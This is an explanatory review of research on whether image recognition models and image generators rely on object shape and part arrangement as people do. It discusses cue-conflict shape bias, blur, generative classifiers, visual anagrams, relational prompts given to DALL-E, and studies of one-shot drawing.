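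When they used noise only in training, the shape bias rose to 57 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 0.57 and error consistency rose slightly, to 0.24. So the network did learn to rely more on shape. The remaining 21 points of shape bias came from adding noise to the test images, which hides the texture.

Wolff and colleagues point to a simpler cause in the case of Imagen. Jaini and colleagues used only the part of Imagen that generates small images, so they had to shrink every test image to 64 by 64 pixels, which blurs it. Recognition models usually work with 224 by 224. Wolff and colleagues shrank the test images to 64 pixels, enlarged them again, and tested a large OpenCLIP model, a publicly available version of CLIP, on them without retraining it. Its shape bias rose from 60 to 91 per cent, and its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35, which is higher than Imagen's.

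The best simple blur did even better, giving OpenCLIP a shape bias of 96 per cent, an accuracy of 0.72 and an error consistency of 0.37. The first two match the human averages, and the third is about halfway between Imagen's score and the agreement between people. With blurring, ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, had a shape bias of 80 per cent, slightly more than Jaini and colleagues achieved by training with noise.

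Blurring the images is arguably fair, because people lose fine detail too. The optics of the eye and the early stages of vision filter out some of it, and people lose more when they see an image for only 200 milliseconds, as in the benchmark. Wolff and colleagues estimated what people can see in that time from measurements of how much contrast people need to detect stripes of different widths. When they filtered the images to match, OpenCLIP's error consistency was 0.365, practically the same as with the best blur. Much of the difference between people and recognition models on this benchmark may therefore come from how much detail reaches each of them, rather than from what they know about objects.

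### Does learning to generate images teach a model about shape?

Imagen's 99 per cent shape bias is now poor evidence that it recognises objects by shape as people do. OpenCLIP was not trained to generate images, yet its shape bias rose most of the way to that level when it was given images as coarse as Imagen's. This shows that shrinking the images is enough to produce a strong shape bias, but not that it caused Imagen's. Showing that would require testing a version of Imagen that takes larger images.

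The shape bias of the other two generators is harder to explain this way. Stable Diffusion received images 512 pixels wide and Parti 256, yet both had a shape bias above 90 per cent. Parti also isn't a diffusion model, so noise in training can't explain its result. And a network can prefer shape without ignoring fine detail. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81 per cent but coped worse with blur than the ordinary version.

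The generators differ from recognition models in more than their objective, so the more direct evidence comes from Chang Ortega and colleagues, who changed only that. Their network produces one number for each label, and they use these numbers twice. For an image x and a label y with the number f(x, y),

probability of label y = exp(f(x, y)) / sum over all labels of exp(f(x, ·))

probability of image x is proportional to the sum over all labels of exp(f(x, ·))

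Suppose the only labels are "cat" and "dog". An image that scores 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" has a 0.88 probability of being a cat. So does an image that scores 1 and -1, because the difference between the scores is the same. But the sum of the exponentiated scores is 22.8 for the first image and only 3.1 for the second, so the network assigns the first about seven times the probability of the second. The second might be a cat's outline with the wrong insides. Generative training depends on this difference in the sums, which training on labels alone ignores.

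They then trained the network to maximise

(1 - α) × log probability of the label + α × log probability of the image

with the second part rescaled so that neither swamps the other. At α = 0 the network learns only to label images, and at α = 1 only to judge how probable they are.

The shape bias increased with α and came close to 70 per cent in the best mixtures. Part of the analysis excludes α = 1, because a network that never learned to label images gives unreliable answers. The increase with α is the best evidence that a generative objective itself favours shape. The likely reason is that local texture is often enough to choose a label, whereas a probable image has to be coherent as a whole.

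The effect is much smaller than the results for the three generators suggested, since 70 per cent is far below the human 96. It may also arise partly because the network learns to discount fine detail. Chang Ortega and colleagues made repeated small changes to cue-conflict images to raise the probability that their network assigned to them. In networks with α of at least 0.3, this increased the shape bias further, and the images lost fine texture but kept their overall shape. In the network trained only on labels, it made almost no difference. So learning to generate images and learning to discount fine detail are not necessarily rival explanations, because the first may lead to the second.

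*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives a broader reason to think the training objective matters. A shortcut is a clue that happens to go with a label in the training pictures, such as grass in pictures of cows. The paper reports that generative classifiers outperformed ordinary ones on several realistic tests with images unlike those in training. This fits the idea that a model that has to account for the whole picture is less likely to rely on one convenient clue. It does not necessarily mean that the model relies less on texture or more on shape.

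Learning to generate images seems to make a model rely more on shape, but a model can get a near-human score on the cue-conflict test without learning to generate images.

### Changing the answer with a prompt

One can ask a vision-language model to pay attention to shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, using the cue-conflict images and a wide range of models, all now old. When the models chose from a list of the 16 categories under a neutral prompt, their shape bias was between 53 and 74 per cent. Most had a stronger shape bias than CLIP (about 60 per cent), although many of them used CLIP to encode the picture.

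The researchers then wrote prompts that asked for the shape or the texture, such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." They also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, telling it the shape bias and accuracy that the last one had achieved. With prompts alone, they could move the shape bias as low as 49 per cent and as high as 72 per cent, with little effect on accuracy. Asking for texture usually changed the shape bias more than asking for shape, which often gave about the same result as the neutral prompt. The automatic search used the same images as the final test, so the prompts it found may not work as well on other images.

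The wording of the question can change whether the model names the shape or the texture, so the part of the model that encodes the picture evidently passes on information about both. A model that calls the cat an elephant may therefore still have encoded the cat's shape. Yet the answers were very one-sided. In one model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers for only 17.7 per cent of images. Usually the model assigned nearly all the probability to one of them and rated the other no more likely than an unrelated category.

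People also have a default that is hard to change. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to name the texture and ignore the shape. As Gavrikov and colleagues point out, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70 per cent, so they still relied on shape about as much as the most shape-biased of these models.

### Newer generators as classifiers

These tests are difficult to repeat on the best current generators. The method needs the network's prediction errors for every label, which outsiders can't get from a commercial service that returns only finished pictures. It is also slow. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* describes such classifiers, especially those built on diffusion models, as requiring an impractical amount of computation to run.

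Fathi and colleagues compared two public generators, Stable Diffusion 2 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3, which replaces the convolutional design with a transformer. They measured how well each model recognised objects from 20 categories, but didn't use cue-conflict images. On unaltered photographs, the older model got 91 per cent right and the newer one 42 per cent. When they changed the texture of the background, the scores fell to 72 and 27 per cent.

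The newer generator may have learned just as much about objects but be less suited to this scoring procedure. The two models differ in design, size and training data, and Fathi and colleagues note that the accuracy of diffusion classifiers is very sensitive to the model and to the noise levels used for scoring. For the same reason, we can't infer a current generator's score from the results for Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti.

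Much of the strong reliance on backgrounds comes from the whole-picture scoring described in the previous section. A shortcut is something a model learns from its training pictures, so this reliance does not necessarily contradict the finding that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

Fathi and colleagues also tested whether a classifier can tell which of two objects has a particular shape. For a picture of a square table and a round clock, for example, the classifier chose between a description with a square table and one with a round table. Stable Diffusion 2 was right 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. OpenCLIP was right 38 per cent of the time, because it tended to choose the description that gave the table the clock's shape. With one object in the picture, Stable Diffusion 2 had scored 81 per cent and OpenCLIP 98 per cent. When the researchers used Stable Diffusion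 2 to reconstruct the scene with the prompt "a square table and another object", it left the table much as it was and made parts of the clock square.

A similar test involved the parts of objects. A picture might show a tree next to something with wheels, and the model had to choose "a tree with leaves" over "a tree with wheels". OpenCLIP chose the other object's part in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for the diffusion classifier. But the diffusion classifier chose the correct part in only 11 per cent of cases, about as rarely as OpenCLIP. Even with a single object, each model matched it with its characteristic part only 36 per cent of the time.

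## Does relying on shape mean knowing how the parts fit together?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model classifies 1,280 cue-conflict images and names the shape of 300, the texture of 100 and something else for the other 880. Shape bias is calculated from only the 400 shape and texture answers, so the model scores 75 per cent even though it named the shape of fewer than a quarter of the images. Random guessing among the 16 categories would match the shape about 80 times and the texture about 80 times, for a shape bias of 50 per cent. Random guessing therefore gets a more human-like score on this measure than ResNet-50, which scored 22 per cent.

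Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, use a version that takes accuracy into account:

corrected shape bias = sqrt(n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)) × sqrt(n_shape / number of images)

This lowers the invented model's score from 75 to 42 per cent. A model that named the shape of 960 images and the texture of the other 320 would still score 75 per cent.

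Even a model with a high corrected score may have learned little about how an object's parts fit together. It could recognise the cat under the elephant skin from one pointed ear, wherever the ear was in the picture. Some critics of the cue-conflict test argue that it measures reliance on shape badly, and others argue that it doesn't measure whether a model has learned how parts are arranged at all.

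### Objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how Geirhos and colleagues built the test. When style transfer gives a boat the texture of a chair, it also copies the chair's colours and bits of its outline. The texture covers the background too, so it fills the whole picture while the shape takes up only part of it. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

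An experiment by Doshi and colleagues supports the objection about backgrounds. When they removed the texture from the background and left it on the object, corrected shape bias rose substantially across their 86 models. Ordinary networks gained about as much from this as they would have from training on repainted photographs. The evidence about icons is weaker. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their experiment, but it had no conflicting images, so we can't tell how much the icons had mattered.

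*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* questions whether people can recognize the shapes and textures. In its user study, 88 people named the shape in some images and the texture in others. Their agreement on the cue-conflict images, measured by a version of kappa for many observers, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. If people often can't tell what a texture is, they have another reason to answer with the shape.

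The same paper objects to limiting the networks to a short list of answers. When convolutional networks could choose from their usual 1,000 labels, they named the shape of 4 per cent of the images and the texture of 21 per cent. When they had to choose from the test's own categories, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. From these averages, the shape bias works out at 16 per cent with the full list and 40 per cent with the short one, for the same networks and images. The paper treats the full list as the truer test. However, people had only 16 answers to choose from, and Firestone's argument that people and machines should face the same constraints favours the short list.

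### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues removed cues from images and measured how much accuracy fell. They chose 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories and made four altered versions of each photograph. For two versions, they cut the photograph into squares and shuffled them, using 9 large squares to break up the overall shape or 36 small ones to break up local shape as well. For the other two, they either smoothed its surfaces with a filter that preserves strong edges or removed its colour. Twenty people viewed the images for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a mask, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

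The table shows each observer's accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |

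The ResNet-50 with basic training performed far worse on images cut into small shuffled squares than on smoothed images. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They add that better training can greatly reduce the reliance on local shape, as it did for the other ResNet-50.

However, Burgert and colleagues' measurements show that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape, so the two losses aren't comparable. The basic ResNet-50 also looks quite dependent on texture compared with people, since smoothing reduced its accuracy by a fifth and theirs by 2 per cent. Burgert and colleagues had also mostly picked photographs that another ResNet-50 labelled with the most confidence, which may have made the networks look better than they are.

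We also learn little about arrangement from this experiment. People were nearly as accurate when nine squares were in the wrong places, probably because a single square often showed enough of the object, such as a dog's face, to identify it.

### Measuring shape and texture separately

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* proposes a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, in which the two cues no longer compete. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each category has 300 images, and each image contains only the one cue, as far as the researchers could manage. A model ranks all its labels for an image, and its sensitivity to a cue is

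sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label)

A correct label scores 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Shape preference is the sensitivity to shape divided by the sum of the sensitivities to shape and texture, and texture preference is 1 minus shape preference.

A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images and 0.49, practically no preference, on the new images. The paper also compares 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differ in training. On the cue-conflict images, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes shifted towards shape more than networks whose training was meant to encourage the use of shape. On the new images, every kind of shape-focused training produced a significant shift towards shape, but training to resist misleading changes did not.

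The paper counts this as a success because it matches what the researchers expected each kind of training to do. That is a weak check, since one purpose of such a benchmark is to find out what training does. The categories also differ between the two halves of the test. Convolutional networks got 46 per cent of the shape images right and 63 per cent of the texture images, which could just mean that the clocks in the shape images are harder to recognise than the strawberries in the texture images. Still, unlike a single ratio, the separate scores show that some kinds of training made networks better with both cues, and that the more accurate networks tended to use both.

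### What survives of the original finding

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* acknowledges a practical reason for using cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues first considered purer images, such as sketches, but these were so unlike photographs that standard networks did badly on them. A network may fail on a sketch because it has never seen one. Style transfer kept the images closer to photographs while still putting shape and texture in conflict.

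Other experiments, which didn't use style transfer, also found that networks made poor use of shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested networks on objects with unusual surfaces, such as a teapot with the texture of a golf ball, and the networks classified these by texture. The networks also did badly on glass ornaments that people recognise easily, and they couldn't recognise outline drawings. They did better on silhouettes, which have no potentially confusing lines inside the object, but still did far worse than people.

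It therefore seems safe to say that the older networks used shape less well than people did, but the size of the gap is uncertain because it depends heavily on the images and the scoring. The near-human shape biases of image generators were measured with the same cue-conflict images, so they are uncertain for the same reasons.

### Silhouettes put together wrongly

Biederman's cup and pail have the same two parts, so a model that knew only the parts couldn't tell them apart. There is some evidence that networks learn about parts. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reports that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to the edge properties that distinguish geons. The networks also accounted for people's judgements of shape on several sets of images where earlier models had mostly failed. *Configural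 relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* reports that networks could classify about 40 per cent of silhouettes. But a network could do all this using only short stretches of outline. Baker, Lu and colleagues suspected from the pattern of errors that networks use these local features and have no access to the overall shape.

Baker and Elder directly tested how parts are arranged in 2022. They cut silhouettes of animals in half across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. The altered bear still has a bear's head and legs, but they face in opposite directions. Baker (2022) published the data under the title *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception*, with the images labeled as whole, fragmented or "Frankenstein".

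The arrangement of an object's parts affected people's recognition but not the networks'. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) reports that changes meant to make networks more like the brain didn't change this, and that no network could accurately predict people's answers on each trial. Elder speculated that networks would need training on tasks beyond naming categories.

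Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. But the distinction between local shape and arrangement does seem to be real in people. In *The Contribution of Configural Shape to Object Recognition*, Samet, Kahlon and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from people's scalps and concluded that a separate, late mechanism processes configural shape, which depends on how features are arranged.

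### Picking out the intact picture

*Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called DiST that uses photographs instead of silhouettes. For each of 2,400 photographs, a program made two scrambled versions. It started from random pixels and adjusted them until they had the same texture as the original. This is style transfer without the second picture that normally supplies the layout. A scrambled owl still has eyes and feathers, but they are scattered.

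The observer has to find the odd one out among the original and its two scrambled versions. A network's choice is the image whose internal description differs most from the other two. In the human experiment, 32 people completed 16,800 trials. In each trial, they saw the three images for 800 milliseconds and had another 1,200 milliseconds to answer. People might have learned to look for the normal picture, so Wen and colleagues added an extra trial after every ten. It showed a normal picture, its mirror image and a scrambled picture, and the scrambled one was the right answer. These extra trials didn't count towards the score.

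People were right 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 69.4 per cent. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on repainted photographs scored only 52.6 per cent, despite its strong shape bias. Part of that drop may come from training only on repainted photographs, because a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted ones scored 73.3 per cent. Either way, learning to disregard texture did little to make the networks sensitive to how parts are arranged. Maps of which pixels mattered to the network suggest this is because it often relied on a single feature that survives repainting, such as an owl's eye.

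One network, a masked autoencoder, beat people with a score of 93.7 per cent. It learns by filling in hidden patches of photographs. A transformer of the same size that had learned only to label photographs scored 54.8 per cent. Of the networks compared, the masked autoencoder was trained most like an image generator, so this is a hint that learning to produce images may help a network learn how parts fit together.

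A network can pass DiST without recognising anything, just by detecting that one picture has large coherent regions and the other two don't. When Wen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish normal from scrambled pictures, its score rose to 98.6 per cent, but its accuracy on repainted photographs stayed about the same. It had learned to detect the scrambling, which doesn't require knowing where an owl's eyes belong.

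### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues require the observer to name the object. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements, so one might show a wolf and the other an elephant. Psychologists also use anagrams to study people. *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* uses pictures that show something different when rotated, such as a dog that becomes a boot, so nearly all the low-level features stay the same.

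A program generated the anagrams using a diffusion model called DeepFloyd IF. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice. The first estimate uses the picture as it stands and a prompt for a wolf. The second uses the picture with its 16 squares rearranged and a prompt for an elephant. The program then moves the squares of the second estimate back to their original places, combines the two estimates and removes a little noise. Over many steps, the picture comes to fit both prompts, one in each arrangement. All the prompts specify simple black paint on a grey background to keep the texture similar across pictures.

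The Configural Shape Score, or CSS, is

CSS = pairs with both pictures named correctly / all pairs

There are nine possible animals, so the chance of guessing both correctly is 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. A network that considers only which pieces are present, not their order, has to give both pictures the same name, so it could be right about half of the pictures and still have a CSS of 0. Ignoring fine detail, which was enough to give OpenCLIP a near-human shape bias, doesn't help a network tell the two pictures apart, because the fine detail is the same in both.

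Doshi and colleagues tested 86 recognition models on 72 pairs. Two of the models were transformers of the same size with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 75.0 and 76.4 per cent. The first, SigLIP, was trained on captioned pictures and had a CSS of 77.78 per cent (56 pairs), while the second was trained on ImageNet's labels and had a CSS of 23.61 per cent (17 pairs). ResNet-50 scored 12 pairs. The 86 models' scores on a larger set of 1,440 pairs correlated at 0.99 with their original scores, so the small number of pairs isn't a serious problem.

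The CSS correlated at 0.64 with corrected shape bias, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other. More tellingly, three methods raised shape bias a great deal but the CSS hardly at all: training on repainted photographs, training against misleading changes, and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals.

SigLIP's lead may come partly from training on more paintings, and not only from sensitivity to arrangement. Captioned pictures from the web include many paintings, while ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, and the anagrams look like paintings. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can name single anagram pictures, so the style doesn't explain their low scores. This only partly answers the objection, because a network that struggled with the style would also get one picture of a pair right more often than both.

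The human score comes from people who saw all 144 pictures in random order, each for 750 milliseconds followed by half a second of noise, and chose among nine icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the score as a line without stating the number, and they describe the best models as approaching it. The icons matter less here than in the cue-conflict test because there is no texture answer to steer people away from, but they could still make the task easier by reminding people what shape to look for.

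### How far does a network have to look?

A network might pass the test using only the seams, where the edges of neighbouring pieces meet differently in each picture. Doshi and colleagues checked this with networks that can use only small areas, at most 33 pixels wide. These networks named between one and four of the 72 pairs correctly, so the seams alone don't seem to be enough.

Doshi and colleagues then restricted the attention layers of DINOv2, one at a time. DINOv2 is a transformer trained on unlabelled pictures, with a CSS of 61 per cent. It divides a picture into patches 14 pixels wide, which exchange information through these layers. When each patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps of it, the CSS fell sharply, especially when the restricted layer was a middle one. When each patch could receive information only from patches further away, the CSS hardly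 changed. The transformer with a CSS of 23.61 per cent depended less on distant patches.

This is direct evidence that the network uses information beyond a patch's immediate surroundings, but the term "long-range" overstates the distance. Two steps come to 28 pixels, and each piece of an anagram is 64 pixels wide, so the restriction kept patches from using much of their own piece as well as the other 15. The experiment doesn't show that the network needs the whole animal. It might need only the head, assembled from a few neighbouring pieces.

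A network's score also depends on how it represents position. The low-scoring transformer stores a fixed position for each patch. Versions that represent where patches lie relative to one another had a CSS of 39 to 53 per cent, up to about twice as high, with the same kind of training on labels. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) also report that high-scoring models preserve the positions of patches into their deeper layers while using information from distant patches to update what each patch represents. Marr and Nishihara's modules were likewise meant to capture relations between positions.

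But an anagram is cut into squares that don't follow an animal's parts, so a cut may run through the middle of a leg. A network could score well by comparing each picture with stored views of wolves and elephants, as view-based theories say people do, without representing a leg as a part or encoding that there should be four. Doshi and colleagues note that the test doesn't directly measure how objects are composed of parts. It can show that a network is sensitive to arrangement, but this isn't enough to show that the network has a part-whole abstraction.

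### The generators have yet to take the test

A diffusion model, DeepFloyd IF, made the anagrams, but none of the 86 models that took the test was a generative classifier, and no score for one appears to have been published since. Making the same pieces look like a wolf in one order and an elephant in another doesn't show that DeepFloyd IF has the ability the CSS measures. The program supplied the target animal for each arrangement and used the model's output for both arrangements at every step, which is a different task from naming the animal in a finished picture. The successful anagrams also don't show how often the method fails.

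We can't infer the generators' missing CSS scores from their strong shape biases, because the training methods that raised shape bias in recognition models barely changed the CSS. Evidence from related training methods is mixed. The masked autoencoder did better than people on DiST, but Doshi and colleagues argue from their own results that filling in hidden patches isn't enough to produce the best models' strong sensitivity to arrangement. A generator could plausibly score anywhere between ResNet-50 and SigLIP.

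Researchers could test this by scoring each picture against nine prompts, one per animal, with the method that Jaini and colleagues used. The plain grey backgrounds should help, because backgrounds easily affect a diffusion classifier's results. DeepFloyd IF would be a poor choice of model because its own noise estimates shaped the pictures. It would probably make small errors with the right prompt even if it could not recognise animals in other pictures. An autoregressive generator would be a fairer choice.

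The results would also bear on a suggestion in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026). The paper found that networks trained only to take in images didn't explain some of people's behaviour with shapes, and it suggests that these networks may lack the ability to draw, or imagine drawing, a shape step by step. Image generators do produce shapes, but a diffusion model works on the whole picture at once rather than stroke by stroke, so a low score from one wouldn't rule out the suggestion.

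## How do generated images fare when people judge them in experiments?

In most of the experiments described so far, models labeled, sorted or scored pictures supplied by researchers. Researchers can also have people judge images that a model generates, but failures are then hard to interpret. An image may not match its prompt because the model processed the words incorrectly, because it hasn't learned how the things in the image go together, or because it has learned this but drew them badly. Some experiments include comparisons that help separate these causes.

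### A box on a knife

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, tested OpenAI's diffusion model DALL-E 2 on 15 basic relations, many of which psychologists think people grasp early in life or see at a glance. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "tied to", and seven involved an agent, such as "pushing", "kicking" and "helping". For each relation, they randomly chose five pairs from a list of six objects and six agents to make prompts like "a box on a knife". DALL-E 2 made 18 images for each of the 75 prompts. Each of 169 people then saw ten prompts with their images and selected every image that matched its prompt.

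On average, people accepted an image 22 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for physical relations and 28 per cent for relations with an agent. "Touching" had the highest rate, at 42 per cent. Only "touching", "helping" and "kicking" were significantly above 25 per cent.

For "touching", people accepted 87 per cent of the images of "a child touching a bowl" but only 11 per cent of those of "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman argue that a model that understood the relation could apply it to any pair. They also found that DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon, and suggest that it had simply seen many pictures of spoons in cups. The higher score for "helping" may be partly due to generous judges, who could interpret one robot touching another as helping it.

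This is good evidence that DALL-E 2 had no general grasp of these relations, but it doesn't show what went wrong in each picture. People could only accept or reject an image, so a picture without an iguana counted the same as one in which the monkey and the iguana sat apart.

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with DALL-E 3. They had to reword 25 prompts that broke its content rules, for example by changing "kicking" to "hugging". Agreement was higher than for DALL-E 2 on every relation, and for "on", "near" and "in" it rose from below 40 per cent to above 80. Their statistical test compared 50 pairs of results, the same as the number of prompts they hadn't reworded, so easier wording probably doesn't explain the improvement.

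They then took 30 prompts from the kinds of relation that DALL-E 3 drew best and swapped the two things in each, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. The swap made almost no difference to agreement for "near" and "touching", where the order doesn't affect the meaning, or for "helping". Agreement fell considerably for "on", "in" and "chasing". *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same tendency in other diffusion models, which default to drawing a cat chasing a mouse when asked for a mouse chasing a cat.

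Fu and colleagues examined the images for the swapped prompts that fewer than a fifth of people had accepted. Nearly all the errors were a wrong relation or swapped roles, not a missing animal or object. DALL-E 3 could evidently draw both a rabbit and a tiger, so poor rendering or a lack of knowledge about their parts doesn't explain these failures. The model may have lost the word order, or it may have retained the order but still produced a more familiar scene. Fu and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their direct evidence for it is weak, because a language model's estimate of each prompt's probability correlated with people's agreement at only 0.09.

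DALL-E 3 also struggled with most combinations of two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder. Fu and colleagues suspect that the basic difficulty may be keeping several objects distinct, rather than representing relations. Neither study asked people to draw the same prompts. Few people asked to draw a rabbit chasing a tiger would show the tiger chasing the rabbit, though many would draw the tiger badly.

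### Whose left?

Nobody seems to have repeated the test of these 15 relations with human judges on 2026 image generators. Most newer tests use automatic judges, which can be unreliable. Fu and colleagues had five vision-language models rate DALL-E 3's images, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.43 to 0.56, whereas the ratings of two random halves of the human group correlated at 0.91.

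*Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate automatic judge. It locates the objects and estimates their depth, then a vision-language model determines which way they face. Its results matched those of human annotators 87 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the vision-language model alone.

Their test describes each layout in two ways. Suppose a rabbit faces the viewer and a ball should appear on the right side of the picture. One prompt places the ball on the viewer's right, and the other places it on the rabbit's left. Both prompts ask for the same picture, so if a model draws it correctly from the first prompt but not the second, the layout isn't too hard for it to render.

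All 22 generators did worse with the second kind of prompt. A picture counted as correct only if everything was in the right place and faced the right way. By that measure, GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's 2026 model, fell from 68 to 38 per cent, and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 fell from 64 to 44. Most of the drop came from putting things in the wrong place. GPT-Image-2 placed things correctly in 84 per cent of pictures with the first kind of prompt and 49 per cent with the second.

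The difference was greatest when the object's left was the viewer's right, with average accuracy for the relation across all models falling from 69 to 19 per cent. When the object's left was also the viewer's left, it fell only from 66 to 61 per cent. The models mostly treated "left" as the left of the picture, regardless of whose left the prompt specified.

This is a failure to interpret language, but it also bears on object concepts. To find a rabbit's left, one needs to work out directions from the way the rabbit faces. The description that Marr and Nishihara proposed, with coordinates fixed to the object, would make this easy. The generators either lack such a description or don't use it to lay out a scene. They make the same mistake with hands. Gu and colleagues show a picture of a man facing the viewer who holds chopsticks in his right hand instead of his left.

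When a language model rewrote the prompts to spell out the conversion to the viewer's directions, average accuracy on a smaller set rose only from 25 to 28 per cent. This result doesn't rule out a language problem, because the language model could also get the conversion wrong or change which way an object should face.

*GenOlympiad* (2026) gives a more favourable example: GPT-Image-2 passes a test with eight simultaneous relations, such as a pink eraser inside a white bowl. However, the prompt specifies exactly eight objects and then names ten, so no picture could satisfy it completely. A single example also doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

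Training can remove some failures of this kind. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) compared a generator before and after reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for pictures that an automatic judge scored as correct. On 31 difficult prompts that each asked for two objects in a particular arrangement, the original model drew both objects in 25 per cent of its pictures but never arranged them as asked. When asked for a dog to the right of a tie, it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. After the training, it drew both objects in 95 per cent of its pictures and arranged them correctly in 98 per cent of those.

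The original model could draw dogs and ties, and it sometimes produced the right arrangements. When it made 128 pictures per prompt instead of 32, about 5 per cent of the pictures with both objects were correct. The training may therefore have improved the model's performance more than its competence, though it could also have taught the model something new.

### Drawing new members of a category

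Researchers can rule out misread prompts by using no words. In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task* (2022), Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues showed people a single made-up shape, such as a blob with a spike, and asked them to draw new objects of the same category without copying it. Seventeen people each drew 12 new objects for each of eight shapes, making 1,632 drawings. Other people sorted a sample of the drawings into the eight categories and were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

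The drawings nearly always kept the general character of the outline, so straight-edged shapes led to more straight-edged shapes. They also kept most of the parts. Another group, asked to mark which parts matched, matched 71 per cent of the original shape's area to parts of a drawing from its own category, compared with 18 per cent for drawings from other categories. People often changed the size, direction or length of the parts, but when more than two parts matched, they were in the same order around the body in 77 per cent of comparisons.

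People could have kept the parts in order by stretching the whole shape, without thinking about parts, and Tiedemann and colleagues include such warping among the likely strategies. The 17 per cent of comparisons in which the parts were in a different order are better evidence that people did think about parts, because moving a spike past another part requires treating the spike as a separate thing.

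Some parts also mattered more than others. When Tiedemann and colleagues replaced the most distinctive part of a drawing with the most distinctive part of a shape from another category, correct sorting fell to 32 per cent. Swapping the least distinctive parts reduced it only to 69 per cent, so people use particular parts to decide what an object is. However, the researchers built the original shapes from a main body and up to five parts, which probably made the parts easier to notice than those of many natural objects.

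People also sometimes changed the number of parts. By a rough estimate, they added new parts in 8 per cent of cases and left parts out in 4 per cent. This is reasonable when they have seen only one example, since someone who had seen a single hand couldn't know whether every hand has five fingers.

### How original can a recognisable drawing be?

In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) gave generative models a similar task. They used drawings from an online game in which people have 20 seconds to draw a named object, and sorted them into 665 categories of 500 drawings each. The models trained on 550 categories. For each of the other 115, they received one typical drawing and had to produce new ones.

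A model could make recognisable drawings by copying the example, or varied ones by scribbling, so *Diversity vs. Recognizability* (2022) had proposed scoring drawings on both recognisability and diversity. Recognisability is how often a classifier assigns the drawings to the right category. Diversity is how much the drawings within a category differ in the features that another network extracts. Diffusion models came closer to people on these scores than two older kinds of generator did.

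Diversity is a single figure for a whole category, so Boutin and colleagues added a score for each drawing:

originality = distance between the features of the drawing and those of the example

Among drawings with an originality of 0.75, the classifier recognised 96 per cent of people's, about 92 per cent of the best diffusion model's and 87 per cent of a plain diffusion model's. The gap between people and models widened as drawings became more original, and no model matched people at high originality.

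The best model used guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the example at every step. With the score defined earlier, as the direction in which a picture becomes more probable, the formula is

guided score = (1 + g) × score with the example - g × score without it

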